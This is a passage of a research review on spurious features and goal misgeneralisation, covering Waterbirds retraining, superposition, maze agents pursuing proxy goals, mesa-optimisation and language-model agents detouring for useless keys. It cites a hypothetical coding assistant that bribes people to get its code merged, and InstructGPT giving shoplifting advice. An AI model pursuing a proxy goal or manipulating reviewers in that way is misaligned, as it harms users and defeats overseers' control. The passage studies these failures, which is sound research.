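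Concept ranking did better in a comparable check by Janizek and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on simple shapes so that one feature counted against a label, then tested it on images where that feature usually accompanied the label. Concept ranking identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated features with the model's answers. In a separate test, concept ranking failed on features about an object's position in the image.

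### Whether the ignored feature is missing or unused

A network that sorts objects by colour may have no usable information about their shape, or it may represent shape well but give it little weight. Its answers can be the same either way when colour and shape separate, so researchers have to look at its activations to tell which is true.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, did this with *decoders*. They trained two kinds of convolutional network from random weights on images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They then froze each trained network, recorded its activations on many images, and trained a single linear layer to predict a feature from those activations. If the layer succeeds on new images, the feature is decodable.

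When two features coincided perfectly, one always ended up much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture. This order matched how decodable the features were before training, as the availability account in the previous section would predict. Geirhos and colleagues found the opposite preference, for texture over shape, so which feature a network favours depends on the images as well as on the type of network.

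Training sometimes made the feature the classifier relied on less harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though that feature predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, an early image network, this happened to shape when shape coincided with colour. The less-used feature usually remained partly decodable.

Another experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, using strings of 32 ones and zeros as inputs, comes closer to a feature that is truly missing. A network could extract an easy feature by adding some of the digits, but a hard feature required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things holds. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network favored the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time.

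A decoder could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network used it, and more powerful decoders did little better. The individual digits that made up the feature remained about 80% decodable even when the network did not use it. The network still represented the digits but had not combined them into the hard feature.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues got more favourable results on Waterbirds. They trained networks on versions of the dataset in which bird and background coincided to different degrees, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey.

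| Coincidence in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks could recognise the birds almost equally well once the background was gone, apparently because the bird and the background contribute almost independently to the output. A classifier computes a score for each class before giving its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the "waterbird" side and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". Without the forest, the total is 2 and the answer is correct.

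If the problem lies in how the network weights its features, it should be possible to correct the weighting without changing the rest of the network. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with a procedure called *deep feature reweighting*. They first train a network as usual on the unbalanced data. They then discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores, and freeze everything before it. They fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out examples, with equal numbers from all four groups and a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

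On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the best rival method in the comparison, which retrains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because using the background improves average accuracy. The task in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of the images, and worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

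Retraining the last layer was less effective against texture bias. Doing this with repainted pictures raised an ImageNet network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. Part of the preference for texture is therefore in the last layer, but most of it seems to be in earlier layers.

The new last layer also depends on what the balanced set contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the method's worst-group accuracy fell substantially on coloured digits when the make-up of the rare group changed between training and testing. The balanced set also includes cases where the features separate. Retraining can reveal that a network has a usable feature for birds, but someone has to supply examples showing that birds are what the designers care about.

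### When the coincidence is total

The standard Waterbirds training data contains 240 exceptions, images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, from which a network could learn about birds. When bird and background always match, there are no exceptions, yet the network in the table still reached 94% accuracy on grey backgrounds. That network had already trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird, and may have learned its bird features there. If so, the result is little evidence of what a network can learn from training on perfectly coinciding features.

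The 38.4% figure is also hard to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the reverse task, in which the network had to name the background and the bird was the proxy. When the features coincide perfectly, the two tasks have the same correct answers in training. A network that simply followed the background should do very well on the reverse task, but worst-group accuracy was only 36.1%.

If the networks in the two experiments behaved alike, these figures imply that they answered according to the bird on about 38% of one separating group and about 64% of the other. They would have favored the same answer in both groups, either "water" or "land", and given it a little over 60% of the time. This is a weak form of the "A or B" or "A and B" rule from the earlier table. Low worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the networks relied mainly on the proxy.

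Experiments without pretraining avoid the doubt about ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights on digits in five classes, each with its own colour. When colour and class always coincided in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on digits whose colours were random. The network had therefore kept much of the information about shape, even though colour alone was enough for its task.

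But a decoder can also succeed by using activations that developed for another purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complex picture. They trained one network on the top digit alone, then retrained its last layer on complete images to classify the bottom half. When the bottom half was also a digit, this network reached 92.5% accuracy. A network trained on both halves, which always coincided, reached about 99%, so it had learned something about the bottom digit. When the bottom half showed clothing or vehicles, the two networks did about equally well. For vehicles, the network trained on the top digit alone reached only 61.4%, where chance is 50%.

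*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) points out that if an encoder (the part of a network that extracts features) has discarded a feature, a classifier built on top can't recover it. This limits what any method that works on a fixed network can achieve. The paper also found that several earlier remedies, developed on data where the proxy sometimes failed, did not work when the proxy predicted the label perfectly.

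*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) describes an intermediate case, a version of Waterbirds with one group of separating cases missing from training. On that group, ordinary training scored 54.8%. The best of twelve alternative methods reached 68.6%, and eight did worse than ordinary training. Leaving out even one of the two separating groups seems to make the problem much harder than it is in the standard test.

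### Two features in one direction

A network can also store two correlated features together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units than features and then reconstruct the list. The networks often stored each feature as a direction in the space of activations, with some interference between directions. They kept correlated features at right angles to each other when there was room, and otherwise sometimes stored them as a single combined direction.

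A model can represent two highly correlated features with a single direction and lose little of their variance. Suppose each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is *r*. Their total variance is 2, and a single direction for their sum preserves 1 + *r* of it. In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation between bird and background is about 0.87, so a merged direction would lose less than 7% of the variance. If the features always coincide, it loses nothing, and a second direction has no use. A classifier doesn't have to reconstruct its input, so there is even less reason for it to represent the features separately.

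A black cross and a red ring produce the same half-strength signal along a merged direction. A new last layer given only this signal couldn't distinguish them, however much balanced data it was trained on. Last-layer retraining can therefore work only if the network represents the two features differently elsewhere.

The tools researchers use to find concepts can also merge features that the network represents separately. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, each a candidate concept, and approximates each activation using only a few of them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when the dictionary has fewer directions than there are underlying features, those directions mix correlated features.

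A sparse autoencoder can merge two features that always coincide, even if its dictionary is large. Suppose a network represents bird and background at right angles, each with strength 1. A common form of sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty equal to the total strength of the dictionary entries it uses. Separate entries for bird and background give a penalty of 2, while one diagonal entry with strength √2 rebuilds the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41. If every image contains both features, training will favour the single entry, and a researcher who reads the dictionary will find one concept where the network has two. Training the autoencoder on images that contain only one of the features as well would remove this particular reason for merging them.

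### When "two concepts" describes the network

Decoding two features from a network is not enough to show that it has two concepts, because a concept has to be usable separately from others. For example, a decoder reached 92.5% accuracy on sevens and nines using a network that had seen only zeros and ones. A fair test compares the trained network with one that had no reason to learn the feature, then checks whether changing one feature while holding the other fixed has its own effect on the output.

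The Waterbirds networks come close to passing. Bird and background contribute almost independently to the score, and a new last layer can rely on the bird instead of the background. The exclusive-or network fails when it relies on the easy feature, because it then does not represent the hard feature, which exists only in the experimenters' description of the data. The coloured-digit network is harder to classify. Its 77.3% suggests a usable representation of shape, but without a comparison to a network trained on colour alone, it is unclear how much of that result came from learning about shape.

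Even when a network has two concepts, they may not be the two an observer expects. OpenFlamingo's "tattoo" direction responded to surgical ink, and its "hair" direction responded to scalps. The labels came from the researchers' word list, and the only way to tell what the directions tracked was to look at the images.

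## What reinforcement learning agents pursue when two goals separate

An image classifier that relies on the wrong feature only gives a wrong label. A reinforcement learning agent takes many actions in a row, so it can skilfully pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the designers trained on the *intended objective*, and the reward the agent later appears to maximise the *behavioural objective*.

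An agent can also fail in a new environment because its skills stop working. When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the images in their coin game, for example, the agent could no longer play properly. Such an agent earns little reward, but it doesn't accomplish much else either. An agent that runs competently to the wrong place can do more damage because it can still avoid obstacles and find routes.

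The usual ways of improving an agent may not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, a world model of how its actions change the world and a reward model of what earns reward. A better world model should reduce failures of skill. But if the reward model is systematically wrong, a better world model helps the agent plan towards the wrong goal.

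### A test for goal-directed behaviour

To define competent pursuit, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in a run. On one explanation, an *agent* produced the trajectory while trying to maximise some reward. On the other, a *device* produced it by following a fixed rule from observations to actions, with no objective. Each explanation is an average over many candidates:

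*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

*p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*)

Here *τ* is the trajectory, *R* is a possible reward function, *d* is a possible device, and *η* is the prior weight of each candidate. A trained system misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

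The starting weights matter a lot. Suppose there are 400 possible target squares, each weighted 1/400, and four possible devices, each weighted 1/4 and each always moving in one direction. A single straight run to the right then favours the device that always moves right over an agent with a target. A shortest route that turns a corner favours the agent, since none of the devices turns.

Langosco and colleagues checked the test on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated by rule. Some paths led reliably to the goal's former square after the goal had moved, and the test gave these a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. Other paths moved at random until they met a memorised route, and the test gave these a probability of 0.07. The devices in this check took as input only the kind of square directly ahead, so a richer set of devices might have explained more of the paths.

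The researchers watched what their game-playing agents did, proposed an objective that would explain it, and in the coin game tested that objective against an alternative. They did not apply the formula to these agents. They acknowledge that sensible weights over objectives are hard to choose and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in a complex environment.

### The coin and the cheese

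In the coin game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

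An agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it slightly less often, so the coin may have had some influence on them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the reward, so any influence the coin had was weak. (Rohin Shah's group did not run the simplicity-bias experiments described earlier.)

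Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement, and a larger share helped more. An agent that missed the coin in all of those levels would have lost only 0.2 points out of 10 per training level on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for average reward can leave an agent with the proxy goal when such levels are rare enough, and proposes minimising the worst-case shortfall instead. The threshold probably depends on the game. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

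The maze experiment was less encouraging. When the researchers moved the cheese out of its usual corner, the agent, a mouse, went to the corner anyway. It often did so even after training in which the cheese's position varied near the corner, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. One likely reason is that going to the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese when the cheese is only a few squares away, so these exceptions reduce its reward very little. By contrast, a coin placed at random in a level can be far from the end.

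In both games, the walls, obstacles and routes changed from level to level during training. Langosco and colleagues argue that some variety of this kind is a precondition for goal misgeneralisation. Without it, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves and fail in new levels. The varied levels taught the agents robust skills but not which goal to use them for, because the reward was always in the same place.

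### Keys and chests

In the coin and cheese experiments, the proxy coincided perfectly with the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the proxy, collecting keys, was a step toward the goal, opening chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so in a maze with three chests and six keys, three of the keys were useless.

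The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests. This earned it no extra reward, and the delay lowered its score on the measure used in training, which counts later rewards for less. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

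Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys made an attractive proxy because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards. This advantage is different from the simplicity and availability discussed in earlier sections. Keys may be no easier to detect than chests, but the agent got more practice at collecting them, and in the training mazes this always led to reward eventually.

The agent's response to the pictures in the corner is hard to explain if it valued keys because they open chests, since it had already collected the keys they showed and could have used them. It seems to have responded to the sight of a key, which in training had nearly always meant there was something useful to pick up.

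### Correct rewards, and learning without rewards

Shah and colleagues set out to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. One of their examples is an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It moved around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It earned reward for visiting the spheres in the correct order, which changed each time, and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. Sometimes it was joined by a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and carry on by itself after the partner disappeared.

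In training, whenever the partner was present, following it meant visiting the spheres in the right order. Shah and colleagues separated the two with an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop. Training never rewarded following itself, but part of it required the network to predict where the partner was, which probably made the partner's position an easy feature to use.

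This example also helps with a gap in Langosco and colleagues' definition, which requires low reward but doesn't set a threshold. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an outcome with what would have happened if no agent had been deployed. Both agents misgeneralise their goals, but by this standard the coin agent that runs past a coin does no harm, because it scores zero, the same as if no agent had been deployed. The agent that follows the anti-expert does harm, because it collects penalties it would have avoided by standing still.

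Another of Shah and colleagues' examples involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknowns. In each example, the computer asked a user for the values of exactly two letters and then gave the answer. The instructions were for the computer to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher generally handled new expressions with one or three letters correctly, so it had not just copied the number of questions. But when an expression had no letters, it still asked a question first. Given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, and after the user supplied it, answered 8.

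In all ten examples, asking for whatever is unknown had coincided with asking at least one question. Gopher's weights did not change, so the prompt alone created the ambiguity. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanied the paper, concludes that any learning system can misgeneralise in this way. That seems right if a "goal" is just a task that the system's behaviour accomplishes. But many people would probably call Gopher's redundant question a bad habit, and it is much less obvious that Gopher was *trying* to ask a question than that the agent was trying to stay with its partner.

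Sometimes an agent's own actions create the situation in which two goals separate. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields to destroy the monsters that chased it. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around, so shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples instead. It did this less than an agent that wanted only shields would have, so its behaviour fell somewhere between the two goals. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

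It can be hard to tell whether the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned "give an informative answer" from harmless questions, where informative and acceptable answers coincide. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. They also point out that most of their examples were built to misgeneralise, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in practice.

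### Colour against shape in a thousand agents

Langosco and colleagues' experiment with a yellow gem shows how easy it is to misidentify an agent's goal. After training on yellow lines, their agents chose the yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agents often couldn't see both objects. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64, which in a sample of levels made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about a fifth of the time. If each object's visibility was independent of the other's, an agent with no preference that went to whatever it could see would choose the gem in about 65% of cases. The observed 89% is still well above that, but it is weaker evidence of a preference for yellow than it seemed.

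Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used small five-by-five mazes in which both objects were always visible and neither could block the way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. They found that an agent heading for a yellow line accidentally crossed an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as the sign of a full preference. To check that skills were intact, they counted the steps a trained agent took to reach an object, which averaged about four, compared with 96 for a random agent.

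The preference for the gem over a red line survived all this, but it often disappeared when the line was green. The earlier explanation was that agents rely more on either the red or the green channel to find yellow. An agent that relies on green will see a green line and a yellow gem as equally bright, and will barely detect a red line. The backgrounds helped to hide this at first because their colours were not spread evenly over the channels. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the backgrounds black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When choosing between a red line and a green line, the agents then split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

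The agents in each of these groups were trained the same way and differed only in random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Some seeds produced very unusual agents. Only one of the 512 agents trained to find a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another performed worse than chance when the lines had only one colour channel. Anyone who trained just a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed both.

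The channel explanation accounts for only part of the variation in the agents' choices. One agent chose green lines over red lines, and red lines over yellow gems, which suggests that it had learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries any signal. They expected this to remove the problem. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, and the researchers say they can't explain why.

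Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where some goals could be specified explicitly and others could not. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and which one they pursued at a given time was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle details of the environment act as a hidden instruction, so that the agent pursues one goal when a certain detail is present and another when it is absent. If so, it may be a mistake to ask which of two goals an agent has learned, since the answer could change with these details.

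### Whether the agents have goals

The word "goal" in these experiments can be read as a summary of behaviour. Shah and colleagues explicitly read it this way, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as if it had aims. In their definition, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if the system doesn't represent the goal or want anything. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the behaviour fit some unintended goal and not the intended one. It also requires that the system be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little prompting or fine-tuning would get it to do the task well. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't include the capability condition.

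The other reading is that the system contains an objective, which it uses to choose its actions. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the clearest version of this in 2019. They called it *mesa-optimisation*, in which a trained model searches for actions that score well on an objective it represents internally. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by searching for three numbers that fit her past choices, one each for cost, stops and night-time travel. Her true preferences are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But she has only chosen non-stop night flights over flights with a stop, and the numbers 1, −5 and 2 fit those choices just as well. An assistant with these numbers will book expensive night flights for her. Its wrong goal is stored explicitly as these three numbers, so anyone could read and correct it.

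It is much less clear that the coin agent contains anything like this. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and one of their experiments counts against a single stored objective. Their agents had two outputs, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. These estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. If the actor had been seeking what the critic rated highly, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

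The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same training, even though they shared most of a network. Only the actor moves the agent, so in principle it could have had an objective of its own. But an agent can follow "keep going right and avoid what's in the way" without representing any destination. Similarly, in the colour experiments, a detector for green pixels and some skill at navigating mazes would explain much of what the agents did.

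If the coin agent has a set of habits, it should run right in levels that resemble its training, and there is little reason to expect anything cleverer. A system that represents a proxy and plans towards it could find routes to the proxy that it never used in training. Shah and colleagues' worries about future systems depend on this kind of planning. They imagine a programming assistant whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button on its code. At first, writing good code is the best way to do this, but a more capable assistant might find that bribery works better. They consider the story implausible in its details, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Still, the behaviour of a maze-running agent is not evidence that future systems will have a stable goal of this kind.

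Language models are a better place to look for an internal objective, because they can plan in some detail and researchers can give them a goal in plain words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on a grid presented as text. The model did about equally well after the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid or swapped the start and the goal, as one would expect if it were responding to the task. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

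Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Most of its moves were optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal ones went towards the key. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model unaffected by the key would presumably pick it up about half the time, though the paper doesn't report how often the model took the same route without a key there. The key also reduced how often the model reached the goal, from 75.5% of runs to 71.4%.

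This looks a lot like the agent that collected too many keys, but the cause must be different. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes where every key helped it earn a reward. GPT-OSS-20B received no reward for keys in these tests, and its prompt named a different goal. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games during its training, and that the stated goal did not always override this association. The behavioural reading is that the model had mostly the intended goal and a slight tendency towards another. The internal reading is that it might have had only the intended goal, with the key interfering somewhere between the goal and the choice of a move.

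Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to work out the contents of each square of the grid from the model's activations. The resulting map was approximate, but it usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to this map, as were 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Mistakes that were optimal on the map might come from a model that is pursuing the right goal but misrepresents where things are.

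The 58% figure should be treated with some caution. It was 88% on grids with few walls and 37% in full mazes. On an open grid, several moves can lie on a shortest route, so a mistaken move has a good chance of looking right on a slightly wrong map even if the model never uses the map. Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the researchers had decoded the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. The network contains information about the goal, but there is so far little evidence that the model uses it, in the form the researchers decoded, to choose its moves.

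## How earlier training influences which feature wins

If a language model takes a detour to collect a useless key, it probably learned to associate keys with progress earlier in training. Testing this would mean training the model again without the keys, which is far too expensive for a large model but easy for a small maze agent. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal each, one for every combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, which gave 96 more agents with different training histories. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

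Brown and Young first checked whether the agents chose consistently between unfamiliar objects. The object scores described earlier rest on the assumption that an agent's chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would break this assumption, and nothing in training ruled out such preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the 276 test pairs and used them to predict the agents' choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.7% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly stable rankings of unfamiliar objects, although a few detectors of different strengths could produce such a ranking without any internal goal.

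Shape generally influenced these rankings more than colour did. Cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest.

The two-stage agents kept much of what they had learned in the first stage. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage also changed what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, but Brown and Young saw no strong order effect when the goals had nothing in common.

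### Each stage as a projection

*Latent policy gradients* is Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences from an agent's training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten weights, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

*V* = *φ* · *Sw*,

where *φ* lists the object's features as ones and zeros, *w* holds the weights, and *S* is the *saliency matrix*, which sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. In the simplest case, *S* is diagonal and gives each feature a strength *s*<sub>i</sub>. The value of an object is then the sum of *s*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub> over its features.

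Doing nothing has a value of 0, so the simulated agent reaches a goal of value *V* with probability *p* = *e*<sup>*V*</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>*V*</sup>). Training increases *p* + *τh*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of randomness that is highest at *p* = 0.5. The entropy term stops *V* from growing forever, because the gradient with respect to *V* is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *τV*), which reaches zero when *V* = 1/*τ*.

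Many settings of the weights give the goal a value of 1/*τ*. With two weights, these settings form a straight line on a graph, and with more they form a hyperplane. Gradient ascent moves the weights at right angles to the hyperplane, so they end at the nearest point on it. This is a projection, and its formula is

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> + [(1/*τ* − *V*<sub>old</sub>) / ‖*S*<sup>T</sup>*φ*‖²] *S*<sup>T</sup>*φ*.

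Suppose shape has strength 2 and colour has strength 1, so that *S* = diag(2, 1), and let *τ* = 0.2. The weights start at zero, the goal is a red cross, and training has to raise the goal's value to 5. The weights move in the direction (2, 1), which has a squared length of 5, and stop at 2 and 1. The red cross then has a value of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. An object that shares only the goal's shape has a value of 4, and one that shares only its colour has a value of 1. If an agent has to choose between these two objects and reaches either one, it reaches the one with the right shape first about 95% of the time, since *e*<sup>4</sup>/(*e*<sup>4</sup> + *e*<sup>1</sup>) ≈ 0.95.

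These values are in the same 0.8 to 0.2 ratio as the linear model's shares for features of strength 2 and 1. The shortfall 1/*τ* − *V* has the same role as the shared prediction error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. A second stage starts from the first stage's final weights. If the agent already values one feature of the new goal, the shortfall is therefore smaller and the other feature gains less, as in blocking.

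The table below extends the example to two stages, giving diamonds a strength of 1. The last column shows how often the agent would choose a black cross over a red ring, assuming that it reaches one of them and that black and ring have no value of their own.

| Training history | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of diamond | Chooses the black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
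| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 3 | 2 | 73% |

In the second row, red is already worth 2.5 when training on red crosses begins, so the two features need to gain only 2.5 more to reach the required 5. Cross and red share this gain in the ratio 4 to 1, so cross ends at 2 and red at 3. The agent trained on the same two goals in the opposite order makes the opposite choice in the test. Knowing an agent's most recent training data and the strength of every feature is therefore not enough to predict which coinciding feature it will follow.

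The projection also explains why learned values persist, since each training stage changes only the weights of features that its goal has. In the second row, diamond keeps its value of 2.5 throughout the training on red crosses. If two goals share no features, their projections don't affect each other, so the order of training makes no difference. With a full saliency matrix, these statements are only approximately true, because training on one feature can change the value of another.

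### How well the method predicts the agents

Brown and Young fitted the method to 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The method uses the same 57 fitted parameters for every agent, 55 of them in the saliency matrix. The fitted *τ* is about 0.7, which gives a fully trained goal a value of about 1.4, so the agents' actual preferences were much weaker than those in the example.

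The fitted matrix also shows that shape is stronger than colour only on average. The squared strength is 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue and 4.5 for red, but only 3.5 for diamond. This agrees with the opposite preferences of the red-cross and red-diamond agents described at the beginning, but the matrix was fitted partly to data from those agents, so the agreement is not an independent test.

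A better test is to fit the method only to agents with one stage of training, then use it to predict what agents with two stages do. Brown and Young compared the method with a version that ignores the order of the stages and one that uses only the last stage. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted chances of reaching each object, or neither, are from the observed ones, so lower is better.

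| Method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Earlier training clearly matters, because the version that considers only the last stage does much worse. The evidence that the order of the stages matters is weaker. When Brown and Young fitted the methods to all agents, ignoring the order made the results almost no worse. This may partly reflect their choice of goals, since a diagonal saliency matrix predicts an order effect only when the two goals share exactly one feature, which was true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors. The gap between using and ignoring the order is larger in the last column. The first three methods should be nearly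 identical when fitted to one-stage agents, so most of that gap comes from how they combine stages. Brown and Young also suggest that their method doesn't yet fully capture the order effects.

All the agents had the same convolutional network, learning algorithm and type of maze, and none had more than two stages of training. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it can't represent a preference for red crosses beyond the preferences for red and for crosses. Each training history was run with only one random seed. However, if seeds had determined most of the preferences, no method that knew only the training history could have predicted them this well.

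The preference for shape is the finding least likely to generalise. The agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line favoured colour instead, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that choice to individual colour channels. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, but the agents that preferred the gem were convolutional too, so this bias can't be the full explanation. The shapes, colours and image processing also differed between the experiments. Estimating the saliency matrix for each new set-up is probably better than expecting either feature to win in general.

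### Grammatical and surface features

The maze agents started with random weights, but language models usually learn a new task after *pretraining* on a large amount of general text. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how the amount of pretraining affects which of two coinciding features a model uses.

Warstadt and colleagues built 20 ambiguous classification tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. For example, every sentence labeled 1 might contain both an adjective and the word "the", while every sentence labeled 0 contained neither. After fine-tuning, a model that had learned the grammatical rule would label "A small cat slept" 1 and "The cat slept" 0, and a model that had learned the surface rule would do the reverse. They scored each model from −1, for consistent use of the surface feature,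 to 1, for consistent use of the grammatical feature.

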